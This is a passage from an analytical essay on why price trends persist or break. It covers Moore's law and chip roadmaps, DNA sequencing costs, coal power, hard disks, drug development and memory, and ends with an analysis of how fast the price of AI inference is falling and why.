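Intel and others reportedly withdrew around 2012, and the roadmap's last edition appeared in 2016. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, then launched a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. Like its predecessor, it covers the next 15 years, but it includes applications and computer systems as well as chips.

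### Did the forecast make itself true?

Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that "in one respect" his law had "become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and so put in the effort.

The dates are evidence against a strong version of this claim. The number of components on the most complex chips grew fastest before the mid-1970s, when it roughly doubled every year. By Moore's account, nobody was planning by the forecast then. The first roadmap came about three decades after the first chip. Computers were also improving exponentially before they contained chips. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946, when computers used vacuum tubes, to 2009.

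Chip makers' promises to one another were not enough to sustain the trend either. A faster chip helps little if the computer's memory or cooling cannot keep up, and a faster computer sells only if people have a use for it. Growth had to continue in chips, in complete computers and in the number of users at the same time, or the slowest of the three would have held back the others.

A shared target also cannot create a technical route where none exists. Carmakers would fail to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol even if they all agreed to try. Chip makers could follow a schedule because a chip consists of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that keep working when engineers shrink them.

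Tuomi goes further and denies that there was a regular trend to explain. The transistor count of Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s and early 1980s, then about every 33 months, and about every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count then jumped when Intel put fast memory on the processor chip. Selective data made the early trend look smoother than it was. Mollick reports that Moore's graph showed no chips from 1965 to 1968 because no product in those years came close to what factories could make.

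Tuomi is right about the irregularity, but the claim that Moore's law "never was valid" is too strong. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one every 24.5 months, almost exactly Moore's revised forecast. The popular 18-month version fails badly, since it would have put about 1.5 billion transistors on the Pentium 4.

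Memory prices varied even more. The table gives Flamm's figures, which are based on world average prices up to 1999 and South Korean export prices after that.

| Period | Average yearly change in DRAM prices |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% |
| 1980–1985 | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | −17% |
| 1995–1999 | −46% |
| 1999–2005 | −29% |
| 2005–2011 | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% |

Chip prices fell as fast in the 1970s, before the industry had a roadmap, as they did in the late 1990s, when it had one. Gluts and shortages explain part of the variation in how fast prices fell, but a shared timetable for technology clearly did not make them fall at a steady rate.

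The learning curve is a different explanation for the long-run pace. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes the view of Wally Rhines, former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, that chips improved steadily because companies gained experience, as in most manufacturing. The total number of transistors ever made also grew roughly exponentially, so by Sahal's identity a learning curve and a timetable would produce much the same line on a chart. Irwin and Klenow's finding that practice on one generation of memory chip did little to make the next one cheaper counts against the simplest version of Rhines's view.

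The case for coordination is stronger if it includes expectations that nobody wrote down. Japanese firms planned around the fourfold steps in memory long before the roadmaps existed. Tuomi rejects the self-fulfilling account but gives another example. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, who later co-founded Intel, promised to sell Fairchild's chips for far less than they then cost to make, counting on that cost to fall. The low prices attracted buyers, whose orders gave Fairchild a reason to make the savings it had assumed. Tuomi writes that this became accepted practice in the industry. Such expectations can help bring about the expected progress even if no one consults a graph.

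The formal roadmaps are best judged by how the pace changed after they began. The move from three-year to two-year manufacturing generations that Moore recalled came a few years later, in the mid-1990s. Each generation made the smallest features about 30% narrower, so a transistor needed half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Flamm calculates that if processing a given area of silicon always costs the same, halving a transistor's area every three years cuts its cost by 21% a year, while halving it every two years cuts the cost by 29%. If the old pace would otherwise have continued, the roadmaps therefore added at most about eight percentage points to the annual fall in transistor cost.

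The industry's roadmaps probably don't deserve all the credit for the faster pace, because Intel was speeding up for its own reasons. It had stopped making DRAM in 1985 and neglected its factories, and by 1991 it was adopting new manufacturing generations three years after the leading memory makers. To catch up, it began introducing a new generation every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it caught up in 1997. Intel was so large that it would have put pressure on its rivals even without a roadmap. Flamm, who later worked as a consultant for Sematech, still concludes that explicit coordination apparently sped up the industry for over a decade.

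The acceleration is also harder to see in density than in the launch dates of new generations. *Moore's Law, past and future* estimates density from the minimum spacing of wires multiplied by that of transistor gates, and finds that it doubled every 2.2 years (26 months) from 1994 to 2002. Mollick's figure for memory chips in the preceding period is the same. The two series measure different things, and the earlier memory chips gained density from cleverer layouts as well as finer lines, so the match does not refute the acceleration, but it is a reason not to rely on launch dates alone.

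Some shared expectations also went unmet. Chip makers had periodically switched to larger silicon wafers, the discs on which they make many chips at once, and each switch sharply reduced the cost of processing a given area. In 2005 Intel's chief manufacturing technologist projected that 450-millimetre wafers would arrive with the 22-nanometre generation. Intel introduced that generation in 2012 on the old 300-millimetre wafers, and in 2017 the larger ones had still not appeared. Then the two-year cycle broke down, even though Intel had a public schedule, strong competitors and waiting customers. Intel had built its marketing around the cycle since 2007, but the successor to its 2014 14-nanometre generation slipped to late 2019 at the earliest.

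This evidence suggests that coordination affected when each new generation of chips arrived, perhaps by as much as a year. It did not create the long series of possible improvements that made a schedule worth having.

### Why shrinking paid off for everyone

Those improvements came from an unusual physical property of transistors. In 1974 Robert Dennard and others at IBM worked out how to make a transistor smaller without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to

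C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores for each volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches each second. Shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size and lower the voltage in step. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power use is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Since it also takes up half the area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

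The rule called Dennard scaling meant that a new generation of chips was cheaper, faster and more power-efficient all at once. Makers of memory, processors and computers all had reason to want it as soon as possible, which must have made it easier to agree on a date.

The rule stopped working because transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage gets worse as engineers lower the voltages at which they switch. Voltages could no longer fall in step with size, so faster switching meant more heat. Clock speeds, the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, had risen from about 5 million in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000, but stalled at around 3.5 to 4 billion a few years later. According to Flamm, the performance of Intel's desktop processors on standard tests using ordinary, non-scientific programs improved by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33% a year from 2000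 to 2004, and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016.

Chip makers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps only when programmers can divide the work among the cores. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast, and sixteen cores make it only 6.4 times as fast. This limit matters much less for programs that repeat the same operation on large amounts of data. Heat remained a problem, because a chip could not run all its cores at full speed without overheating.

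Once the benefits of a new chip generation no longer arrived together, customers began to want different things from it. A common date is less useful to the industry when some of its most demanding customers would rather wait. The graphics-chip companies Nvidia and AMD, for example, skipped the 20/22-nanometre generation and waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move on from 28 nanometres.

### The rising cost of each doubling

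Keeping to the schedule took more and more research. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers needed per doubling rose eighteenfold, which corresponds to a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, the industry has to double its research workforce about every ten years to keep density doubling on time. Moore, working inside the industry, had noticed that advances engineers once made "relatively casually" had come to need teams of PhDs. In 1997 Intel expected to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development, and Moore put the industry's total at $20 to $30 billion.

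The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the comparison. If a chip is 32 million times as dense as in 1970, the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, so it should take more people. This is a fair criticism of the idea that researchers have become less productive, which depends on measuring progress in percentages. But the schedule is just as expensive to keep, because Moore's law is also defined in percentages, and a company that wants the next doubling still has to hire the larger team.

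Factories also became more expensive. Moore recalled that staying in the DRAM business in the mid-1980s would have required $400 million in new facilities, and Intel left instead. By 1997 its largest plants cost more than $2.5 billion each, which Moore called "absurd", though there seemed to be no shortage of capital. Under a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. The actual rise may have been slower, since Intel's most expensive plant in 1997 cost $2.7 billion and a Samsung plant announced in 2015 about $14 billion, which implies a doubling every seven or eight years. At Rock's rate, the Samsung plant would have cost about $60 billion. Two plants of different sizes are weak evidence for a rate, but at either rate, fewer companies could afford to build one.

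Chip design also became a large expense. Flamm cites estimates that an advanced design cost under $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. At the 2014 figure, design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if a company sells 100 million of them, and $270 if it sells one million.

The industry could pay these bills because its sales kept growing, often thanks to inventions made elsewhere. Tuomi points to calculators in the early 1970s, the personal computer in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, each of which arrived when chip makers needed new customers. This growth was as necessary as the roadmap, because an industry with an equally good plan but a saturated market would run out of money to follow it.

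### Density and cost per transistor in 2026

In 2015 Intel showed investors a chart of how its costs had changed since 2002, with each quantity set to 1 for the 130-nanometre generation. Flamm read the figures off this chart.

| Year | Generation | Processing cost per unit of area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
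| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

By these figures, the cost of a transistor fell by about 17% a year, even though processing a given area of silicon became two and a half times as expensive. Flamm is wary of the figures because they show area per transistor shrinking by exactly the same percentage in five successive generations, which looks more like a trend line than a set of measurements.

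Several companies that buy their chips from contract manufacturers, including Nvidia and AMD, complained publicly that their costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling, and a marketing director at Samsung said that the cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nanometres. 3DTested's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* likewise dates the end of the decline to the 28-nanometre generation. The disagreement with Intel is partly about which costs to count. Intel's figures cover only the processing of silicon in its own factories, while a customer also has to pay for the design, the photomasks and the manufacturer's profit. Both accounts could therefore be true, at least for products that sell in modest numbers.

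Longer gaps between chip generations slow the decline in cost per transistor, even if each generation still brings savings. If a new generation halves the area per transistor and raises processing costs by 29%, as Intel's did between 2012 and 2014, the cost per transistor falls by about 35%. That is 20% a year if generations are two years apart, but only 8% a year if they are five years apart.

Flamm's evidence ends before 2020, so the situation in 2026 is less certain. Manufacturers are still packing transistors more closely, with a generation labelled "1 nm" due around 2027, but these labels are no longer a reliable way to count doublings. Even in 2017, many in the industry regarded one manufacturer's "10 nm" process as only half a generation ahead of Intel's 14-nanometre process. The cost per transistor is probably falling much more slowly than the 20 to 30% a year it fell in the industry's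 best decades, and for some buyers it may not be falling at all.

Computing for AI has kept getting cheaper despite this. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computing hardware provides per dollar grows by about 30% a year, so the price of a computation falls by about 23% a year. If transistors are barely getting cheaper, most of that decline has to come from other sources, such as chips designed specifically for the arithmetic that AI models use.

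## Genome sequencing and other price trends that changed course

The cause of a smooth price trend is seldom clear from the trend alone, because several causes can produce the same curve. When a trend breaks, anything that changed at about the same time is a possible cause. The best-documented break is in the cost of sequencing DNA, which followed Moore's law fairly closely for six years, then fell far faster, and then slowed to less than half the pace of Moore's law.

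### What the sequencing figures count

Sequencing means working out the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about three billion bases. Since 2001 the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has collected cost reports from the sequencing laboratories it funds. The figures cover labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and machines, with the price of each machine spread over three years. They leave out quality control, developing new methods, project management, and most of the analysis, including fitting the pieces of a genome together.

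The laboratories report what it costs to read a million bases, or one megabase. NHGRI then calculates the cost of a genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

Coverage is the average number of times sequencing machines read each base. They read DNA in short, overlapping fragments, and shorter fragments require more overlap. NHGRI assumed a coverage of 6 until October 2007 and 10 in January 2008, and has assumed 30 since then.

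The result is an estimate, and few laboratories paid it in the early years. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, human DNA did not make up most of the laboratories' output until 2009. The formula gives $13.8 million per genome for October 2005, but the dog genome, which is similar in size and was published that year, cost about $30 million, partly because the project had begun when sequencing was more expensive.

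The product being priced also changed. The figures since 2008 are for laboratories that can align their DNA fragments with an existing human genome, which is much easier than assembling one from scratch. Wetterstrand and LoTempio call the $1,000 genome a "$1000 alignment".

### Fast, faster, slow

The table divides the series into five periods, using the costs that Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand list in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

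| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | −35% a year |
| October 2007 – January 2012 | $7.1 million | $7,666 | −80% a year |
| January 2012 – April 2015 | $7,666 | $4,211 | −17% a year |
| April – July 2015 | $4,211 | $1,363 | −68% in three months |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 | $525 | −13% a year |

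The cost fell by about 44% a year over the whole series, close to the rate that Roodman and Bye's comparison with AI implies. That average describes none of the five periods well. A forecaster using it in 2012 would have expected a genome to cost about $20 by 2022.

NHGRI's chart also shows a line for Moore's law, which starts at the 2001 cost of a genome and halves every two years, a fall of 29% a year. Until October 2007 the actual cost was never much less than half the value on the line. By May 2022 the line had fallen to $78,229, about 150 times the actual cost.

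The Moore's law line in NHGRI's chart is only a benchmark. NHGRI labels it "hypothetical data" and explains that a technology that keeps up with Moore's law is generally thought to be doing very well. The chart doesn't imply that sequencing got cheaper for the same reasons as chips. The comparison also depends on where the line starts. If NHGRI had started it in July 2015, the chart would show sequencing lagging far behind Moore's law, because by May 2022 the line would have fallen tenfold while the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of 2.6.

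The historian November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, calls sequencing and computing "two almost wholly different phenomena". In his account, the comparison helped persuade Americans to be patient with a field that had produced few medical benefits so far, because they had seen computers improve and could expect the same of genomics. He quotes the physician Alan Guttmacher telling a conference in 2009, "We have put Moore's law to shame." The two trends do have one connection, since sequencing relies on computers, but November notes that NHGRI says little about how much of the fall in sequencing costs came from cheaper computing.

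### New machines

The most obvious explanation for the steep fall is a change of method. Until 2007 the laboratories used a technique that Frederick Sanger introduced in 1977. Their machines sorted copies of a DNA fragment by length as they moved through a hair-thin tube, with one fragment per tube at a time. Second-generation machines fixed huge numbers of fragments to a surface and read them all at once.

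Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of sequencing a megabase of DNA fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost of a genome fell only by a factor of five, because the new machines read much shorter fragments than Sanger sequencing did and had to cover each genome 30 times instead of 6. The drop looks more sudden than the change in laboratories was, because the new machines had begun to arrive in about 2006 but the cost series didn't switch from Sanger figures to theirs until after October 2007.

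Most of the savings came after the switch. From April 2008 to January 2012 the cost of a genome fell by a further factor of about 175, as manufacturers improved the new machines and laboratories learned to run them. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who both worked on the NHGRI programme, think better machines were the main cause of falling costs throughout and especially after 2007. They also credit the laboratories with saving money by operating at large scale, preparing samples better and using chemicals more economically.

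This pattern resembles the succession of S-curves described earlier, and it explains why DNA sequencing had by far the widest error range among the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's forecasts. Their formula treats a year like 2008 as an unusually large random shock, but nobody could have estimated the size of that shock from the Sanger years.

### Does a learning curve fit across the break?

Wetterstrand and LoTempio also report how much DNA the laboratories had sequenced in total, so one can calculate a learning rate for each period.

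| Period | Doublings of total output | Fall in cost per megabase | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | 5.1 | 92% | 40% |
| October 2007 – April 2008 | 0.8 | 96% | 98% |
| April 2008 – January 2012 | 9.2 | 99.4% | 43% |
| January 2012 – April 2015 | 1.7 | 45% | 29% |
| April 2015 – May 2022 | 3.4 | 88% | 46% |

No single learning curve fits the costs both before and after the break. At the earlier rate of 40% per doubling, the extra output between October 2007 and April 2008 would have lowered the cost of a megabase to about $260, but it fell to $15. Practice with the Sanger machines could not have produced this drop, because the laboratories were replacing those machines.

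A constant budget is a simpler explanation for the similar learning rates before and after the break, 40% and 43%, than a learning curve that resumed from a lower starting point. If a funder spends the same amount every year, the money buys twice as much each time the cost halves. If the cost falls steadily, cumulative output also eventually doubles with each halving, so an analyst would find a learning rate of 50% even if nobody had learned anything from production. This is the extreme case of Nordhaus's objection, with a demand elasticity of 1.

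NHGRI's budget for the sequencing laboratories changed little compared with their output. It fell from $123 million in 2008 to $86 million in 2012, while total output grew several hundredfold, so falling costs must have caused most of that growth. Over the whole series, the apparent learning rate is 49%, almost exactly what a constant budget would produce.

The data have other weaknesses. The output count seems to begin in 2001, so it leaves out the experience laboratories gained from sequencing the first human genome. It covers only NHGRI's laboratories, but the companies that built the machines learned from customers worldwide. A better test would relate the cost of each type of machine to the number of machines built or runs completed.

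### The $1,000 genome

At a meeting in 2002, someone proposed a target of $1,000 per genome, "to great rolling of eyes", as Jeffery Schloss of NHGRI later recalled. Sequencing a genome then cost more than $50 million. November writes that the conventional wisdom was that improvements to Sanger's method could cut the cost a hundredfold within five years, but that reaching $1,000 would take something new. The hundredfold forecast was too optimistic, as the cost of Sanger sequencing fell less than ninefold from September 2002 to October 2007.

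In 2004 NHGRI launched a ten-year grant programme for better sequencing technology. Schloss, who led the programme, writes in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that it aimed to cut costs a hundredfold in five years and another hundredfold in the next five. The grants went to both companies and universities, for low-risk improvements as well as high-risk projects. About half of the 67 lead researchers had never received money from NHGRI's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health.

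The programme met its first target, a $100,000 genome, on time in 2009, as Drug Discovery News reported in *New NIH/NHGRI grants for harnessing nanoscale technologies to cut DNA sequencing costs*. According to NHGRI's accounting, it missed the second, a $1,000 genome. A genome still cost $4,000 to $6,000 when the programme ended in 2014, and the cost first dropped below $1,000 in February 2019.

It is harder to say how much credit the grants deserve. Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, write that NHGRI's investments "seeded" much of the progress, and Schloss reports that the programme helped fund versions of nearly all the commercial methods that followed Sanger's. But NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program* dates the first awards to October 2004, and the machines that broke the trend reached laboratories only two or three years later, so companies must already have been working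 on them. The grants probably sped up these machines and kept work on rival ideas going, but they are unlikely to explain why the machines existed.

Public money made a clearer difference to slower projects, because few private investors would wait twenty years for a product. In 1995 NHGRI funded two scientists who wanted to read DNA by pulling it through a nanopore, a tiny hole in a membrane. They demonstrated the principle in 1996. The British company Oxford Nanopore brought the first such sequencer to market in 2015, using technology it had licensed from several NHGRI grantees.

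The programme was coordinated in some of the ways people associate with Moore's law. It published a target with dates, and its grant holders met regularly and shared data. NHGRI's own laboratories were ready customers for new machines and told manufacturers what was wrong with them, which made it less risky to invest before a wider market existed. Falling behind also hurt manufacturers, since two of the three main types of second-generation machine had dropped out of NHGRI's reports by 2013.

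The chip roadmap coordinated companies that depended on one another. The sequencing programme instead backed competing methods in the hope that one would reach the target, so they did not need to succeed at the same time. The case shows that an industry can improve much faster than Moore's law without a chip-style roadmap.

### One dominant supplier

The slowdown after 2012 coincided with the rise of one manufacturer, Illumina. Its machines soon did most of the sequencing in NHGRI's laboratories, and from the start of 2013 NHGRI no longer collected figures on the two rival types. Between April and October 2012 the cost of a genome rose by 12%, which Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* describes as the first increase on record.

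NHGRI's figures are costs to the laboratories, so they include whatever profit Illumina made on machines and chemicals. A supplier with little competition can keep more of the savings. The 68% fall in 2015 fits this explanation. It came from Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that used largely the same chemistry as earlier ones and gained speed by running many instruments in parallel. If no scientific advance was necessary, a stronger competitor might have forced Illumina to sell something similar sooner.

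That guess is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it. The easiest improvements to the new method may have run out by 2012, and Illumina brought about the 2015 drop even though it dominated the market. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on Illumina's production costs as well as what its customers paid.

Competition has since returned. Illumina's price fell to $200 per genome in 2023, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. Ultima Genomics, an American rival, announced a $100 genome in 2022 and advertised $80 in 2025. These prices usually cover only the chemicals for a machine running at full capacity, so they are not comparable with NHGRI's figures, which end in May 2022. If the laboratories' full cost kept falling by 13% a year after that, it would be about $280 at the end of 2026. The advertised prices suggest it may be lower.

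### Coal power and the price of fuel

The cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily by 90% between 1902 and 1970 and then rose by 57% by 2006, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010).

More than half of the decline came from higher efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. The earliest plants converted less than 3%. The average reached about 33% in the 1960s and then stopped rising, because heat engines have a theoretical limit (about 46% for a typical design) and real equipment loses some energy at every stage. Another quarter of the decline came from running plants for more hours of the year, which also has a limit.

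Once power stations stop becoming more efficient, the fuel bill depends mainly on the price of coal, which had shown no long-term trend in 130 years. McNerney and colleagues therefore describe coal prices as a fluctuating floor under the cost of electricity. By the 2000s, fuel and construction each made up somewhat less than half of that cost, so even free construction would have cut it by less than half. Raising efficiency from 33% to 43% would be a huge engineering achievement, but it would cut the fuel bill by only 23%.

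The floor explains why costs could not keep falling, but not why they rose. Nearly 90% of the increase between 1970 and 2006 came from construction, which became more expensive partly because new laws required pollution-control equipment. McNerney and colleagues argue that a cost trend may hold only while the product's requirements stay the same. A plant with pollution controls is in effect a different product from one without them.

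### Hard disks

Kryder's law, the disk-drive version of Moore's law, describes growth in the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk. The cost of storing a byte fell by roughly 30 to 40% a year for about three decades, but it has fallen much more slowly since about 2010. Backblaze, which buys drives in bulk, paid about 11 cents per gigabyte in 2009 and 1.4 cents in 2022, a fall of about 15% a year.

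The main cause was physical. A disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains, and if the grains become too small, ordinary heat can flip them and erase the data. Engineers knew they could solve this by using more stable grains and heating them briefly with a laser while writing. But drives that did this did not ship in volume until 2024, more than a decade later than manufacturers had first hoped.

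Three other changes affected the industry in the same period. Floods in Thailand closed hard disk factories in 2011 and raised prices, mergers left only three manufacturers, and flash memory replaced disks in most laptops. The floods can explain only a temporary rise. The loss of the laptop market may have done more lasting harm, because it left fewer sales to pay for a difficult new technology.

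### Drug development

The cost of developing a new drug has instead risen. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. The cost per drug therefore rose by about 8% a year for six decades. They named this trend Eroom's law, using "Moore" spelled backwards.

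Research budgets grew, and many research tools, including DNA sequencing, became far cheaper. Scannell and colleagues suggest several reasons why this did not help. A new drug has to improve on the good drugs already available, many of which are now cheap generics. Regulators have also become more cautious after each disaster, so trials have grown larger and longer. A cheaper laboratory test barely lowers the total cost when most of the money is spent on trials and on drugs that fail in them.

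Output per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then improved somewhat, possibly because better genetic evidence helped companies choose targets. Even so, the earlier decline shows that a field does not necessarily get cheaper when its inputs do.

### Memory chips in 2026

Memory chips became scarce and more expensive in 2026 because AI data centres were buying so many of them. As with batteries that year, the price rise is weak evidence about the cost of production. A new memory factory takes years to build, so when demand jumps, the price rises until some buyers give up. Memory makers have been through many such cycles. The shortage will most likely end when new factories open or AI orders slow, but until then anyone who needs a phone or a server has to pay the higher price.

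### What a trend needs in order to last

These cases suggest five conditions, which are more useful as questions to ask about a particular trend than as a theory. The conditions are untested, and these cases alone can't test them fairly because all five technologies were chosen for an interruption or reversal in the usual fall in price. A fair test would also need technologies that met the conditions and technologies that did not.

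1. Investment in improvement has to keep growing, at least in the usual case where each step is harder than the last. The chip industry needed 18 times as many researchers to keep its pace. Growing budgets are not enough, as drug development shows.

2. Demand has to expand as the price falls. If a price drops by 30% a year, sales must grow by 43% a year just to keep revenue level (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), and revenue pays for the next improvement. Chips repeatedly found new uses, while disks lost one of their largest markets. But demand that grows faster than factories can expand raises the price for a time, as it did for memory in 2026.

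3. The cost has to be far from any physical or material floor. Suppose a product costs $100, of which $20 is raw material with a stable price, and the rest falls by 20% a year. The total falls by 16% in the first year. After ten years it is about $29, and it is falling by only 6% a year. The trend fades long before the cost reaches the floor, so an analyst who knows the cost of materials can see the slowdown coming.

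4. A successor has to be ready before the current method runs out. Sequencing had one in 2008, and the cost fell faster than before. Disk makers had a successor in the laboratory but could not manufacture it in time. A price series cannot show whether a replacement is close, so a forecaster has to look at what engineers have already built.

5. Suppliers have to compete, or buyers may not receive the savings. This condition has the weakest support. Sequencing costs did stall as Illumina took over the market, but they also fell by two-thirds in a single quarter while it was dominant. Competition seems to matter more for how quickly savings reach buyers than for whether engineers can find them.

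## What is behind the falling price of AI

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. He compared this with Moore's law, which "changed the world at 2x every 18 months", and called the fall in AI prices "unbelievably stronger". Doubling every eighteen months is a 1.6-fold gain each year, so on a logarithmic scale the rate Altman gives for AI is five times that of Moore's law.

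Altman's example does not quite fit the claim. He wrote that the price per token, the fragment of text by which AI companies charge, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), a study for Epoch AI by Cottier and colleagues, lists GPT-4 at $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o at $7.50, a fivefold drop. The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model released two months later at $0.26. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 at mathematics and in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers, but worse on a test of general knowledge. Whether buyers were getting the same "level of AI" depends on which test is used.

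In November 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z also estimated that the price of AI was falling tenfold a year, but he was more careful about the causes. Personal computers got cheaper largely because of Moore's law and Dennard scaling, so their prices were easy to predict while those two trends lasted. AI is getting cheaper for several independent reasons, and better chips are only one of them. Appenzeller therefore thought it very hard to say whether the price would keep falling at the same rate. Headlines omit this caution. For example, Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, reported for Tom's Hardware that AI was outpacing Moore's law.

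### The price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye measured the fall in price with five benchmarks in mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at different dates over about three years. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out long intermediate steps before it answers) could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

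That is a 725-fold drop, or about 80-fold a year, much faster than the overall average of 13-fold a year (47% a quarter). Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at the overall average rate since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

Roodman and Bye's ratios to other technologies, such as 18 for lithium batteries, must compare slopes on a logarithmic chart. Dividing 13 by 18 gives 0.72, which would mean that batteries had become more expensive. The natural logarithm of 13 is 2.565, and dividing that by 18 gives 0.1425, or a fall of 13% a year, close to the 16% in BloombergNEF's battery survey. The table repeats this calculation for the other technologies.

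| Technology | How many times faster AI's price falls | Implied yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed score | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 54 | 5% |

These multiples depend on the period. Computing for AI now gets about 23% cheaper each year, and the price of AI is falling ten times as fast as that, not six. In *The plunging price of thought*, the full version of the study, Roodman (2026) describes the fall as faster than any of these technologies "ever fell". That holds for averages over several years, but not for the single quarter of 2015 in which sequencing costs fell by 68%. AI's price is falling only 1.6 times as fast as sequencing costs did between 2007 and 2012, when they fell by an average of 80% a year. Comparing AI's first few commercial years with several decades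 of batteries or electricity will tend to favour AI.

The fall in the price of any one score also slows over time, so it does not follow a simple exponential. The price falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. The later decline is about half as fast in percentage terms, as Roodman and Bye say, but little more than a third as fast in logarithms. Suppose a task costs $100 when a model first manages it, and the rate of decline eases steadily over two years. The price would be about $2.70 after one year and 29 cents after two. In the third year, at 32% a quarter, it would fall less than fivefold, to about 6 cents.

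Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, the 13-fold average depends on new scores entering the data while their prices are still falling steeply, just as successive S-curves can add up to an exponential. If developers stopped reaching new scores, the average would probably fall gradually toward the slower rate.

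### Margins, hardware and algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes. They collected the lowest price on offer for each model between April 2024 and November 2025, then multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark. This gave 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, and smaller samples for AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). For each benchmark they fitted

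log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

Here price is the cost of running the whole benchmark and t is time in years. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts about as much as one from 50% to 68%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have little reason to choose the others.

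Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a fall of roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. The 90% interval for SWE-bench Verified runs from 0.7 to 32, so those data are compatible with no fall.

To exclude changes in profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the same equation to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of computing. They then divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to algorithmic progress. The table applies this reasoning to their estimates, and its last three rows multiply to give the first, apart from rounding.

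| Yearly factor | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Shrinking margins | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2 | 3.3 |

The hardware adjustment is slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which would be right if the cost of computing fell by 30% a year. But they cite an Epoch AI estimate that performance per dollar rises by 30% a year, which lowers the cost by only 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead raises the estimate of algorithmic progress to about 3.6-fold a year. The difference is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, since their 90% intervals run from about 1.4 to 8.

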